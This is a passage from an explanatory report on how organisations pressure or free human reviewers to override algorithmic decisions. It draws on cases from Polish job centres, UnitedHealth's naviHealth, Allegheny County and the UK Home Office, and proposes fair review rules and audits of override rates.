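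This works only if reviewers are accountable for both mistakes. If only A rises to 30, the threshold rises to 80%. Banks drift towards this imbalance when they track each officer's overridden loans, as the EU's capital rules require, but not the refusals that someone should have overridden.

What the officer has to answer for also matters. Under outcome accountability, a manager asks whether the borrower repaid. Under process accountability, the manager asks whether the officer read the file, considered the relevant facts and had a sensible reason at the time. A manager who looks only at outcomes will blame some officers for bad luck, because even a well-judged loan can default.

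A 2026 follow-up experiment by Bernstein and colleagues suggests that outsiders give reviewers credit for a careful process. Nearly 300 mock jurors heard about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. The patient received a clot-dissolving drug, which worsened the bleeding and caused irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan only after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist did a "double read", interpreting the scan once without the AI's result and once with it. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that jurors sided with the patient less often after a double read. The radiologist wrongly disagreed with the AI in both versions, so the more careful procedure made jurors less likely to hold a failed override against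 the radiologist.

Outcomes are hard to ignore, however. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that American judges' performance evaluations are based on the reasoning in their written opinions, not on what defendants did afterwards. But the evaluators may know what happened, and sound reasoning can look weak if a released defendant went on to commit a crime. A branch manager reading an override after the borrower has defaulted faces the same problem. It is fairer to assess the officer's reasons before anyone knows whether the borrower will repay.

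Process accountability can also accidentally discourage overrides. If a bank requires a written justification for each override but none for agreeing with the score, it raises c. The deterrent comes from the difference in effort between the two choices, so requiring two sentences for either one removes most of it. This takes more staff time, and some officers will paste in the same two sentences every day. But an officer who confirms a refusal out of fear would then have to invent a reason for it, or write that the score was the only reason.

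## Workplaces where overriding was discouraged

For five years, counsellors in Polish job centres used a computer system that classified unemployed people. Changing a classification took more work than accepting it, because counsellors had to justify the change in writing. Official figures show that they rarely did so. Few other workplaces have such figures, and most of what is known about pressure on reviewers comes from interviews, leaked documents and court filings.

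### Polish job centres

In 2014 the Polish government introduced a system that sorted unemployed people into three groups, called profiles, at job centres in almost 350 towns and cities. It scored each person on 24 items. Eight, such as age and time out of work, came from registration records, and a counsellor filled in the rest during an interview. The system put about 30% of people in the third profile, which was for those with the most serious difficulties. Job centres offered them little in practice, according to *Poland*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions.

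Counsellors could change the profile, but ministry figures that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* show that they did so in 0.58% of cases. AlgorithmWatch puts the rate at just under 1%. Yet 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once. Those counsellors evidently knew how to do it and had the software permission, so a lack of formal authority cannot explain why they did it so seldom.

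The software recorded every change and prompted counsellors for a written reason. Writing the reason took time, and the ministry could inspect it. The software also displayed a warning, highlighted in green, reminding counsellors that "all the changes of profiles are registered in the system".

*When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) reports an interview with a counsellor who had taken part in the pilot. In the counsellor's account, as quoted by Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, a trainer who had helped design the tool warned staff during training not to correct profiles, because the ministry would check and they would "have to explain themselves". This is one person's recollection of one trainer. The ministry had no direct authority over the job centres, which belonged to local government, and nobody has documented an actual punishment.

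AlgorithmWatch attributes the low figure mainly to lack of time, but adds that staff also feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each counsellor. The average profiling interview that December lasted 5.2 minutes, and in 2015 more than two-thirds took four minutes or less. In four minutes, a counsellor may never learn enough to doubt the result. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025), a later paper on the same system, sorts the influences on counsellors into four types: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Removing the green warning would have addressed only a small part of these influences.

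Counsellors overrode only 0.58% of the profiles, but it is hard to attribute this to confidence in their accuracy. In a government evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed, though a job centre could dislike profiling and still think most of the profiles were right.

Counsellors could also influence the result through the answers they entered, which Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe as working around the system without openly correcting it. The form listed 22 obstacles to finding work, but not homelessness. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" for a homeless person if the main problem seemed to be the lack of an address. Such workarounds left no override in the log, so the ministry could not see some of the judgement it wanted to monitor. Jobseekers could not object because they could not see the form.

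The ministry justified the system by arguing that counsellors' own assessments had been subjective and that decisions varied from place to place. It left counsellors the final say, but its training material described changing a profile mainly as a defence against dishonest jobseekers. Staff could do so if they sensed a mismatch between a person's attitude and their answers. They received less encouragement to change a profile when they thought the score itself was wrong.

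The government decided to scrap the system by December 2019, after Poland's constitutional court ruled that the law should have specified which data the system used. The ruling did not concern the pressure on counsellors.

### UnitedHealth's naviHealth

In 2020, UnitedHealth Group, the largest health insurer in the United States, bought naviHealth, which manages nursing-home and rehabilitation care for Medicare Advantage plans. These plans are the privately run version of public health insurance for older and disabled Americans. The naviHealth algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient with six million earlier patients in a database and estimates how many days the patient will need in a nursing home.

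According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, follow patients through their stay. Coordinators may approve further coverage but may not deny it, and when in doubt they pass the case to one of about 122 physician medical directors. On this account, a coordinator who thinks a patient needs longer than the algorithm predicted has the authority to approve the extra time.

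Former staff, however, told Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT, a health news outlet, that most of their requests to extend a stay were denied and that asking too often could harm their careers. The reporters' 2023 investigation appears on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page.

The strongest evidence comes from internal documents about targets. In 2022 naviHealth expected coordinators to keep their patients' stays within 3% of the days the algorithm predicted, and in 2023 it narrowed the target to less than 1%. The target applied to the combined stays of all a coordinator's patients, so if the algorithm predicted 100 days in total for ten patients, their stays had to total less than 101 days.

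If one of those ten patients needs six extra days of intravenous antibiotics, the other nine must leave a combined five days early for the coordinator to meet the target. A justified override for one patient therefore gives the coordinator a reason to hurry the others. A coordinator with few patients could also miss a 1% target by chance.

The evidence about punishment is weaker than the evidence about targets. Former employees said they could be disciplined, and possibly fired, for missing the target. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for failing to meet performance goals, including the length-of-stay target. She had also missed deadlines for filing documents, which she blamed on her caseload. Her supervisor also held patients' appeals against her, telling her that too many of her patients were appealing. Lynch is the only one of the three former employees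 in that article who gave her name. Others told Ross and Herman that managers questioned whether staff who repeatedly sought longer stays needed retraining.

UnitedHealth denied that it gave employees incentives to refuse care and said that medical directors make all denials, based on Medicare's criteria. A naviHealth spokesperson said the 1% target was one of several measures, that supervisors looked into the reasons when someone missed it, and that the company did not apply it to individual patients or judge anyone on it in isolation. The spokesperson thus accepted that the target existed but disputed how much it mattered. A coordinator can still reasonably worry about a measure that is only part of an appraisal.

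The company's account also depends on the medical directors' independence, and UnitedHealth Group told the court that they decide without relying on nH Predict. In 2019, however, a naviHealth medical director cited the algorithm's estimate of 16.6 days when concluding that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, no longer qualified for nursing-home care. A judge later ruled that her insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment. The case involved another insurer and predates UnitedHealth's purchase of naviHealth.

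In 2021, coordinators complained internally that physicians were cutting off patients who still needed daily infusions. A supervisor replied that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". The company said that it was unaware of these complaints and that it trained its physicians to read the whole file. If the supervisor was right, a coordinator's carefully documented disagreement might not affect the outcome.

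Until November 2023, naviHealth staff who handled requests for rehabilitation could not approve it for most people who lived permanently in nursing homes, and had to refer those requests to a physician. The company said these cases were complex, and that it relaxed the rule after an internal review found that frontline staff could handle more of them. One employee responded, "You tied our hands so tight".

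Nobody has published how often coordinators departed from the prediction, and the closest public figures are denial rates. In October 2024, staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in *Refusal of Recovery* that UnitedHealth's insurance arm had denied 10.9% of advance requests for post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. The company said the report mischaracterised its practices. The rise fits the former employees' description of a company that had become stricter. But these requests were made before care began, while the 1% target applied to patients already in a nursing home, and denial rates do not show how managers treated staff.

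A lawsuit that patients' families filed in November 2023 may eventually provide that evidence. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract and of good faith to continue, as Becker's Payer Issues reported in *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. The main question now is whether the company kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

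The plaintiffs asked for employees' pay and disciplinary records. UnitedHealth Group objected that producing these would be burdensome and that they were irrelevant, though it agreed to hand over coordinators' training materials and the criteria it uses to evaluate medical directors. The objection has some force in a contract case, since UnitedHealth promised that clinicians would decide and made no promise about their bonuses. But if clinicians would lose pay for disagreeing with the algorithm, it is doubtful that they are the ones deciding. On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge wholly or partly granted the plaintiffs' requests in six of seven categories of documents, according to *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* (Becker's Payer Issues).

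In the autumn of 2026 the case was still some way from trial, and the court had not decided what part nH Predict played in denials. In May, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the deadlines for evidence and for class certification, which would let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of other patients. In August, expert reports and the certification motions were still to come, according to the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). UnitedHealth Group restated its defence on 4 September in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026).

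### Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County

Reviewers can feel pressure to agree and still override often. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide which reports of suspected child abuse and neglect the county should investigate. Since 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20 from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses public records to predict whether the county will later remove the child from home. Screeners can override most scores on their own judgement. The system marks calls with the highest scores for mandatory investigation, which only a supervisor can override.

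Kawakami and colleagues interviewed and observed screeners and supervisors for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022). The workers described pressure from the organisation not to disagree with the tool too often. They also had information that the tool's score leaves out, because they heard what the caller had just alleged. A screener might hear a trivial complaint about a family whose long history with public services produces a high score. Interviews can reveal that staff feel such pressure, but they cannot show how many decisions it changed.

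De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova had earlier studied the screeners' decisions in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). A technical fault had made the system display some wrong scores, which the researchers could compare with the scores it should have shown. Screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval.

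The two findings are compatible. Screeners may have had a higher threshold for overriding and so disagreed with the tool only when they were surest. The studies also covered different periods, so the pressure may have grown in between. Overrides were common. The Associated Press reported in 2022 that workers had disagreed with the tool about a third of the time. County officials told the agency that staff could always override the tool and that it was never meant to decide alone.

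Unlike Polish counsellors, Allegheny's screeners had fresh information from the caller and a professional reason to rely on it, since a wrong decision could leave a child in danger or send investigators to a family for nothing. They used what they knew despite a sign-off rule and some discomfort about disagreeing.

### The Home Office's immigration tool

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases to recommend what officials should do next with people who may face removal from the country. In 2024 the campaign group Privacy International published documents about the tool, obtained through freedom of information requests, and reported that officials had to explain in writing why they rejected a recommendation but could accept one without giving a reason.

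The Home Office replied that the tool applies fixed rules to put work in order, and that a human remains responsible for every decision. Neither point answers the complaint that rejecting a recommendation takes more work than accepting it.

This is the least developed of the four cases. Privacy International's material describes how officials were supposed to use the tool, but there is no public override rate or set of interviews to show whether the extra writing changed what they did. The rule may also have had an innocent purpose, since the Home Office would need to know why officials rejected recommendations if it wanted to find faults in the tool. But requiring reasons only for rejections leaves no explanation on file when an official wrongly accepts a recommendation about someone.

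### What a written policy would show

The organisations used different means, and an auditor would have to look for each in a different place.

| Means | Where it appears | Would a written policy show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor sign-off | Allegheny County, for the highest scores | Yes |
| Reasons required only for overrides | Polish job centres and the Home Office | Yes, in the user manual or on the screen |
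| Targets for staying close to the output | naviHealth | Probably not in the review policy, but in staff goals and performance reports |
| Discipline | naviHealth, according to former staff | Rarely, since a personnel file may only mention poor performance |
| Remarks in training | Polish job centres, according to one counsellor | No |

Requiring a supervisor to sign off on overrides is the easiest form of discouragement to find and often the easiest to defend. Allegheny County has an obvious reason to want a second opinion before a screener dismisses a call about a child with a very high risk score. Sign-off can also protect screeners, because they don't carry the blame alone if an approved override goes wrong. It discourages overrides more if the supervisor is hard to reach or resents being asked.

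A rule that requires reviewers to give reasons only when they override is also easy to see, but an auditor may mistake it for good record-keeping. The simplest check is to process one case by accepting the automated decision and another by overriding it, then compare the number of steps.

Targets are harder to spot because they can coexist with a policy that contradicts them. naviHealth could publicly describe its algorithm as a guide and still list a 1% variance among an employee's goals for the year. An auditor who reads only the policy on using the algorithm would miss the target, so the document request has to include appraisal forms and the charts managers show at team meetings.

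Disciplinary records seldom list overriding as the reason. Lynch's dismissal involved late paperwork as well as the length-of-stay target, and her file could accurately list both without showing which one led to her dismissal. Because a single case like hers proves little, an auditor could learn more by comparing staff with similar caseloads and similar paperwork delays, to see whether they fared worse if they departed from the algorithm more often.

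The Polish trainer's warning would leave no record unless someone wrote it down. The slides for such a session might even include a statement that staff make the final decision. An auditor has to interview several attendees, since one may misremember, and preferably without their manager present. The former naviHealth employees who spoke anonymously did so because they feared professional and legal consequences, and current staff have more to lose.

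## Giving reviewers authority and correcting their mistakes fairly

Much of the pressure on Polish counsellors and naviHealth's coordinators came from ordinary management choices, such as an extra field on a screen or a target on an appraisal form. Anyone who sets up a review has to make similar choices: who may override a decision alone, what the software accepts, when reviewers must give reasons, how many cases they are expected to handle in a day, how managers respond to mistakes, and where reviewers can complain.

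### Who may override alone

An organisation can let every trained reviewer override small decisions alone, but it may want a second signature for larger ones. If a bank requires a second signature only for overrides, our loan officer can confirm the refusal of a £50,000 loan in seconds but needs a colleague's agreement to reverse it. If the bank instead requires two signatures for every decision above £25,000, the officer needs the colleague either way and saves no effort by agreeing with the score. The second rule takes more staff time, which the bank can reduce by raising the limit.

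Supervisors may also approve some overrides more readily than others. In the bail system that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges could override the algorithm for any reason without approval. The officers who prepared the judges' reports could recommend an override only in specific situations and with a supervisor's approval. They did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always to detain the defendant. The figures do not show whether officers rarely asked for lenient overrides or supervisors rejected them. But a supervisor has more to fear when a released defendant commits a crime than when a defendant is jailed needlessly. An organisation that requires supervisors to approve overrides should therefore record the requests they reject as well as those they approve.

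The second signature also needs a deadline. The software should hold the refusal letter until the second person replies, and pass the request to someone else if the deadline passes.

Some organisations limit the number of overrides, either openly or by hinting that a reviewer has made enough. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) worked out how a conscientious caseworker would behave under such a limit. A caseworker who can override at most K of T decisions does best by overriding only when the benefit is at least as great as the value of keeping the override for later.

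Suppose a caseworker has two decisions to review but can override only one. Half of all recommendations are right, and correcting a wrong one brings an average benefit of 10, so an override saved for the second decision is worth 5 on average. If correcting the first recommendation would bring a benefit of only 4, the caseworker should let the error stand. The limit on overrides is the only reason for this wrong approval, because the caseworker knows the recommendation is wrong, faces no threat, and cares only about the people affected.

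Pokharel and colleagues compared this model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis, where staff place households in emergency shelter or in scarcer transitional housing. Staff made more exceptions to the usual rule to place households in a type of housing when people had recently left it, and fewer when it was congested. Exceptions also peaked on Mondays and early in the fiscal year, though staffing and intake schedules could explain that. The researchers had to infer the usual rule from the data, so this is weaker evidence than a log of overrides would be. Still, an auditor who sees overrides become rare towards the end of every month should ask whether reviewers think they have a quota.

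### What the software accepts and when it asks for reasons

A screen that offers only "approve" and "refuse" forces reviewers to guess, and the easiest guess is to follow the score. Our loan officer may suspect that a letter is missing from the file, or may be willing to lend £3,000 but not the £5,000 requested. The software should let the officer ask the applicant for more information, change the amount, or send the file to a specialist.

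Reviewers also need a way to report a fault that affects more than one case. If the score treats arrears during illness wrongly in every file, one report to the people who maintain it could help more applicants than 50 overrides. The ICO's audit toolkit suggests having a fall-back for when reviewers find a problem that casts doubt on the system's competence. The organisation could switch to a partly or fully manual process for an agreed period while developers fix the fault.

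Asking reviewers for reasons only when they override a decision makes agreeing easier. It also follows only part of the ICO's toolkit, which includes a log of overrides and a separate item that covers review decisions in general, including what the reviewer considered before deciding.

An officer with 120 cases a day would spend 40 minutes recording reasons for all of them, at 20 seconds each. The bank could instead ask officers to tick the documents they relied on in every case, and to write a sentence or two only for each override and for a random one in ten approvals. Officers would not know in advance which approvals would need a written reason, so they would have some reason to think about all of them. Overrides would still take longer on average than approvals, and the bank has to allow for that when it sets caseloads.

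### Caseloads

Suppose a bank expects our loan officer to handle 120 cases in a 450-minute day, which allows 3.75 minutes for each. An override takes 15 extra minutes, the time allowed for four other cases, because the officer has to phone the applicant, check the letter about the illness and write up the decision.

| Overrides in a day | Extra minutes | Cases finished | Share of the 120-case target |
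|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 120 | 100% |
| 1 | 15 | 116 | 97% |
| 3 | 45 | 108 | 90% |
| 6 | 90 | 96 | 80% |

Unless the bank adjusts the target, this is a penalty, even if every manager welcomes overrides. An officer who makes three overrides and still wants to reach the target of 120 files has about 3 minutes 22 seconds for each of the other 117. Otherwise, the officer can work unpaid overtime or stop overriding.

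Lowering the target for everyone only partly solves the problem, because the bank would still be rewarding officers for agreeing with the automated decisions. If the bank expects officers to override 5% of cases, it can set the target at 100 cases a day, since 100 cases at 3.75 minutes and five overrides at 15 extra minutes fill the day exactly. But an officer who overrides nothing finishes those 100 cases with 75 minutes to spare, while one who makes eight overrides runs 45 minutes over.

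It is fairer to take four cases off the target for every long review, whether or not it ends in an override. An officer who spends 15 minutes on the phone and then decides that the refusal was right has done the same work as one who reverses it. If only overrides reduced the target, officers would have a reason to reverse refusals that they had investigated and found correct. Some officers may prolong reviews to reduce their targets, so managers should check a few of the long ones. Alternatively, the bank can drop individual targets and hire enough officers for the team's total workload.

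A bank cannot work out how much review a system needs from its accuracy alone. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Two of the systems were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but to reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. The amount of review needed also depends on how well an organisation can pick out the wrong answers and send them to a person. A bank should therefore run a trial on its own files before it sets a caseload. Decisions on any files it does not send to officers remain solely automated.

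### When reviewers override and get it wrong

These measures all make it easier for reviewers to override automated decisions. A manager could fairly object that overrides often make decisions worse, and two large studies support that view.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that recruited for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could use or ignore the rating. The researchers counted an exception when a manager hired, say, a yellow applicant and passed over a green one. They calculated each manager's exception rate by dividing the number of exceptions by the largest number possible with those applicants and vacancies. The average rate was 22%.

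Firms introduced the hiring test at different times in different places, and the people they hired with it stayed in the job about 25% longer than those they hired without it. Longer stays mattered to the firms because the median worker left after 99 days, having spent several weeks in paid training. Among 445 managers and about 91,000 hires, workers chosen by managers who ignored the test more often tended to leave sooner, and a rate of exceptions one standard deviation higher was associated with 6–7% shorter stays.

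Hoffman and colleagues checked whether those managers knew something about their applicants that the test did not measure. They looked at applicants whom managers had passed over one month and hired later. Greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and yellows stayed about 12% longer. Greens passed over for yellows stayed only 4% longer than those yellows, an estimate too imprecise to rely on. At the firms that measured output, exceptions did not bring in noticeably more productive workers.

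The researchers did not decide at random which managers could make exceptions. They also could not see job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would seem to have ignored the test. The managers didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had few chances to learn from their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues published the final version in 2018, and the tests they studied are now more than ten years old.

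The bail study by Angelova and colleagues used 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. As with refused loan applicants, nobody can observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released.

The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. They could do this because the court assigned judges to cases almost at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. The records of the most lenient judges helped them estimate how defendants detained by stricter judges would have behaved if released.

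The 62 judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases. They released 54% of the defendants it recommended detaining, and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing. Their overrides added 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%, to the share of released defendants who missed court or were rearrested. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to override. The 10% who outperformed the algorithm did so on both accuracy and fairness.

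Some reviewers also intervene at the wrong times. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, cites Sele and Chugunova's finding that human monitors intervened less often on the least accurate recommendations.

### People and AI working together

Those judges and managers worked with simple scores, and AI has improved since. Newer evidence is more favorable to people who use AI, but it still raises doubts about what reviewers add. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) combined the results of 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI did about half a standard deviation better than people alone. In the smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did about a third of a standard deviation worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

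The same team had found a similar pattern in 2024, in 106 experiments that mostly used older kinds of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises that work, reporting that the losses occurred in decision-making tasks and that people and AI together did better than either alone when people were better at the task than the AI. The studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%, so an employer looking only at accuracy would have used the AI alone.

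*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that people improved by 16 to 24 percentage points when they worked with AI, even with a weak model. But in a second dataset, where the AI gave advice with no further exchange, the teams gained nothing on questions the AI got wrong. Our loan officer's job is closer to that second arrangement, and wrong outputs are the reason for having a review.

These averages cover very different tasks, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn against applying them to any particular workplace. But combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, although the researchers cannot say that dividing the work caused the difference. A bank could try this by having officers check evidence that the score cannot take into account, such as a doctor's letter, before they see the recommendation. The officers would still need the power to change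 the final decision for the bank to claim that they took part in it.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, draws a more radical conclusion from such research. Green examined 41 documents, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws, and argued that most evidence shows people cannot reliably do the oversight these policies depend on. Green therefore argued that the policies do harm by giving governments a false sense of security about faulty algorithms and letting agencies and vendors shift blame to front-line staff.

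Green wants the agency to bear the burden of proof. It would have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. Adding a human would not justify using an algorithm that violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy.

This limits what freedom from penalty can achieve. If a credit score is unsuitable for self-employed applicants, a loan officer with 3.75 minutes per file can't fix that, even with no fear of being penalized. But the argument does not justify keeping reviewers and making them afraid to override. An employer who believes that overrides do more harm than good can automate the decision openly, where the law allows it, and give applicants the safeguards that go with automated decisions. Reviewers who are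 afraid to override cost money and make the system look supervised, while the errors they notice go uncorrected.

### Retraining or moving poor reviewers

A simpler reply to the manager's objection is that officers are free to override automated decisions but are not required to. A bank can also retrain an officer with poor judgement, or move the officer to other work, without punishing disagreement.

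In the bail study, the better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, so a cap on overrides would have restrained both. They differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the worse judges put far more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the better ones put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. The worse judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing that another defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on release. Angelova and colleagues suggest that training could address habits like these, but they did not test any. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, notes that the study's sample of 62 judges is small.

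Pressure to agree seems a poor substitute for training. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied judges facing competitive elections. Just before the vote, these judges became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant, but they returned to normal soon afterwards. Defendants' rates of misconduct hardly changed. An election is not a staff appraisal, but here the prospect of losing a job increased agreement with the algorithm without improving results.

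The hiring study fits the reply less well. Managers who made more exceptions got worse results, so limiting exceptions might have helped those firms. Hoffman and colleagues mention this option, especially for the managers who made the most exceptions, but warn that it could demoralise staff and hold back managers who have useful private information. They also suggest giving managers more feedback on the people they hire, or tying pay more closely to performance. Feedback on every hire would not single out exceptions, because managers would hear about disappointing hires rated green as well as those rated yellow.

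An employer also has to identify the poor reviewers. The bail judges handled an average of about 610 cases each and overrode the algorithm in about 110 of them, but the estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to show who was good. A manager has far less data on a loan officer who makes 20 overrides a year. The manager will learn more by reading a sample of the officer's files, including approvals, and asking whether the reasons made sense at the time.

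Moving a reviewer to another job can itself be a penalty. An officer moved from lending to the post room after three unpopular overrides will not feel protected, even if the official letter describes the move as something else, and neither will the officer's colleagues. A reviewer should be moved only after training has failed, and should keep the same pay and grade.

### The honest-error rule in aviation

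Managers still need to know when they may discipline someone. Aviation has a rule for this because airlines depend on pilots, controllers and engineers to report their own mistakes. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) calls this rule "just culture". Under it, organisations do not punish front-line staff for actions or decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but they do not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

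Article 16 makes this a duty for employers. They may not subject staff to "any prejudice" because of what a safety report contains, whether a worker wrote the report or is only mentioned in it. The European Union made two exceptions. The first is wilful misconduct. The second is a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" together with a profound failure to take the care the situation evidently required, if this causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety.

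A careless mistake is much less serious than that. If our loan officer overlooks a second debt on a crowded screen and grants a loan that goes bad, the bank can give feedback and fix the screen. An officer who takes money from an applicant has committed wilful misconduct. The test also takes the reviewer's experience into account, so a bank can expect a veteran underwriter to spot a forged payslip that would fool a trainee.

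Aviation's rule protects information in reports, but a loan officer's override is a decision. A bank that borrows the rule should therefore protect the decision itself. Otherwise a manager could punish the officer for the override by using evidence from the loan file instead of the officer's report.

Other cases are harder to classify as honest mistakes or gross negligence. An officer who confirms 60 refusals in an afternoon without opening a file seems to have seriously disregarded an obvious risk, but the failure is mainly the bank's if it allows 20 seconds a case and everyone in the team does the same. If an officer makes the same honest mistake five times, no single instance is gross negligence, and the bank should treat the pattern as a problem of competence.

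Hindsight makes this worse, and the aviation wording does not fully guard against it because its test partly depends on whether the conduct caused damage. A bank would do better to consider only how the officer behaved.

People will also disagree about which behaviour is acceptable. *A system safety perspective of 'Gross Negligence'* (2023), a thesis at Lund University, concluded that a common European understanding of the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour is unrealistic. A bank with 40 branches may have the same trouble if each branch manager applies the test alone. One small panel that hears every case and keeps a record of its decisions would at least be consistent.

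### Where a reviewer can complain

Protections are of little use if staff can report a breach only to the manager who committed it. EU aviation law requires each organisation to consult staff representatives and then adopt internal rules on just culture. It also requires each member state to name a body where staff can report breaches, and forbids anyone to penalise them for doing so. DAC's *Just Culture Body*, a page from Luxembourg's civil aviation authority, explains how aviation workers can report a suspected violation to that country's body.

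The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2020) found that 11 member states had failed to designate one of these bodies five years after the rules began to apply, and the Commission opened infringement cases. The Commission also found that colleagues could often work out from the circumstances who was involved in an anonymised report, especially in small organisations. A bank with three reviewers will have the same difficulty with anonymous complaints.

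Reviewers of credit or benefits decisions have no equivalent national body, so the employer has to name someone to take their complaints. The data protection officer is a reasonable choice, because the GDPR forbids organisations to dismiss or penalise that officer for doing the job. Internal audit or a staff representative could also do it. Whoever takes the complaints needs access to appraisals and bonus decisions, and should not report to the head of lending.

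### A model rule

An organisation could put the main points into a short rule and adapt it to its own work:

1. Reviewers may approve or change any output in the cases they handle. Decisions above [amount] need a second signature, whichever way the reviewer decides.
2. Managers must treat wrong approvals and wrong overrides alike. They must judge both by the reviewer's training, the information on file and the time available, and not by how the case turned out.
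3. No reviewer will lose pay, promotion, good shifts or a good appraisal because of an honest mistake. A manager may give feedback, arrange training or ask a colleague to check the reviewer's next cases.
4. If mistakes continue after training, the organisation may move the reviewer to other work at the same pay and grade. It must first examine a sample of both approvals and overrides.
5. The organisation may discipline a reviewer only for deliberate misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk. Someone outside the reviewer's line of management decides whether the conduct meets this test.
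6. Reviewers may report a breach of this rule to [name], and nobody may penalise them for doing so.

The table applies the rule to some invented cases at the bank.

| Conduct | When approving a refusal | When overriding a refusal | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Misses a letter that the software stored in another folder | Relies on a letter that later proves to be a skilful forgery | Feedback, and a fix to the software or the document checks |
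| Repeated mistake | Keeps overlooking income from self-employment | Keeps counting that income twice | Training, then other work at the same pay |
| Serious disregard | Confirms 60 refusals without opening a file, despite having time to read them | Reverses 60 refusals without opening a file, despite having time to read them | Discipline |
| Deliberate misconduct | Confirms a refusal to settle a score with a neighbour | Grants a loan to a friend and hides the friendship | Discipline |

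In every case in the table, the bank should also correct its decision about the applicant where it still can, and should not wait until it has decided what to do about the officer.

Clause 2 will not work if the bank discovers only one kind of mistake. Bad loans become apparent without a check but wrong refusals rarely do, so managers would apply an even-handed rule almost entirely to overrides. To prevent this, the bank has to check confirmed refusals as regularly as it checks overrides.

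## What override figures can and cannot show

Auditors checking whether reviewers really review outputs usually ask for the override log first. In its 2023 guidance, the ICO says that analysing "why, and how many times" reviewers accept or reject outputs is a key part of monitoring risk.

A low override rate is a sign of the routine agreement that the ICO warns about, but it does not prove that reviewers failed to assess the outputs. Reviewers will agree with a system nearly every time if they have learned that disagreeing costs them money, but they should also agree that often if the system is very good.

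### Two firms with the same override rate

If reviewers never override a correct output by mistake, three things determine the override rate:

override rate = share of outputs that are wrong × chance the reviewer notices × chance that a reviewer who notices records an override

Fear acts mainly on the last of these. The table shows two invented firms that each review 10,000 outputs.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
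|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 200 (2%) | 1,000 (10%) |
| Wrong outputs that reviewers notice | 150 (75%) | 750 (75%) |
| Overrides they record | 150 (all) | 150 (20%) |
| Override rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Errors nobody noticed | 50 | 250 |
| Errors a reviewer noticed but approved | 0 | 600 |
| Errors left standing | 50 | 850 |

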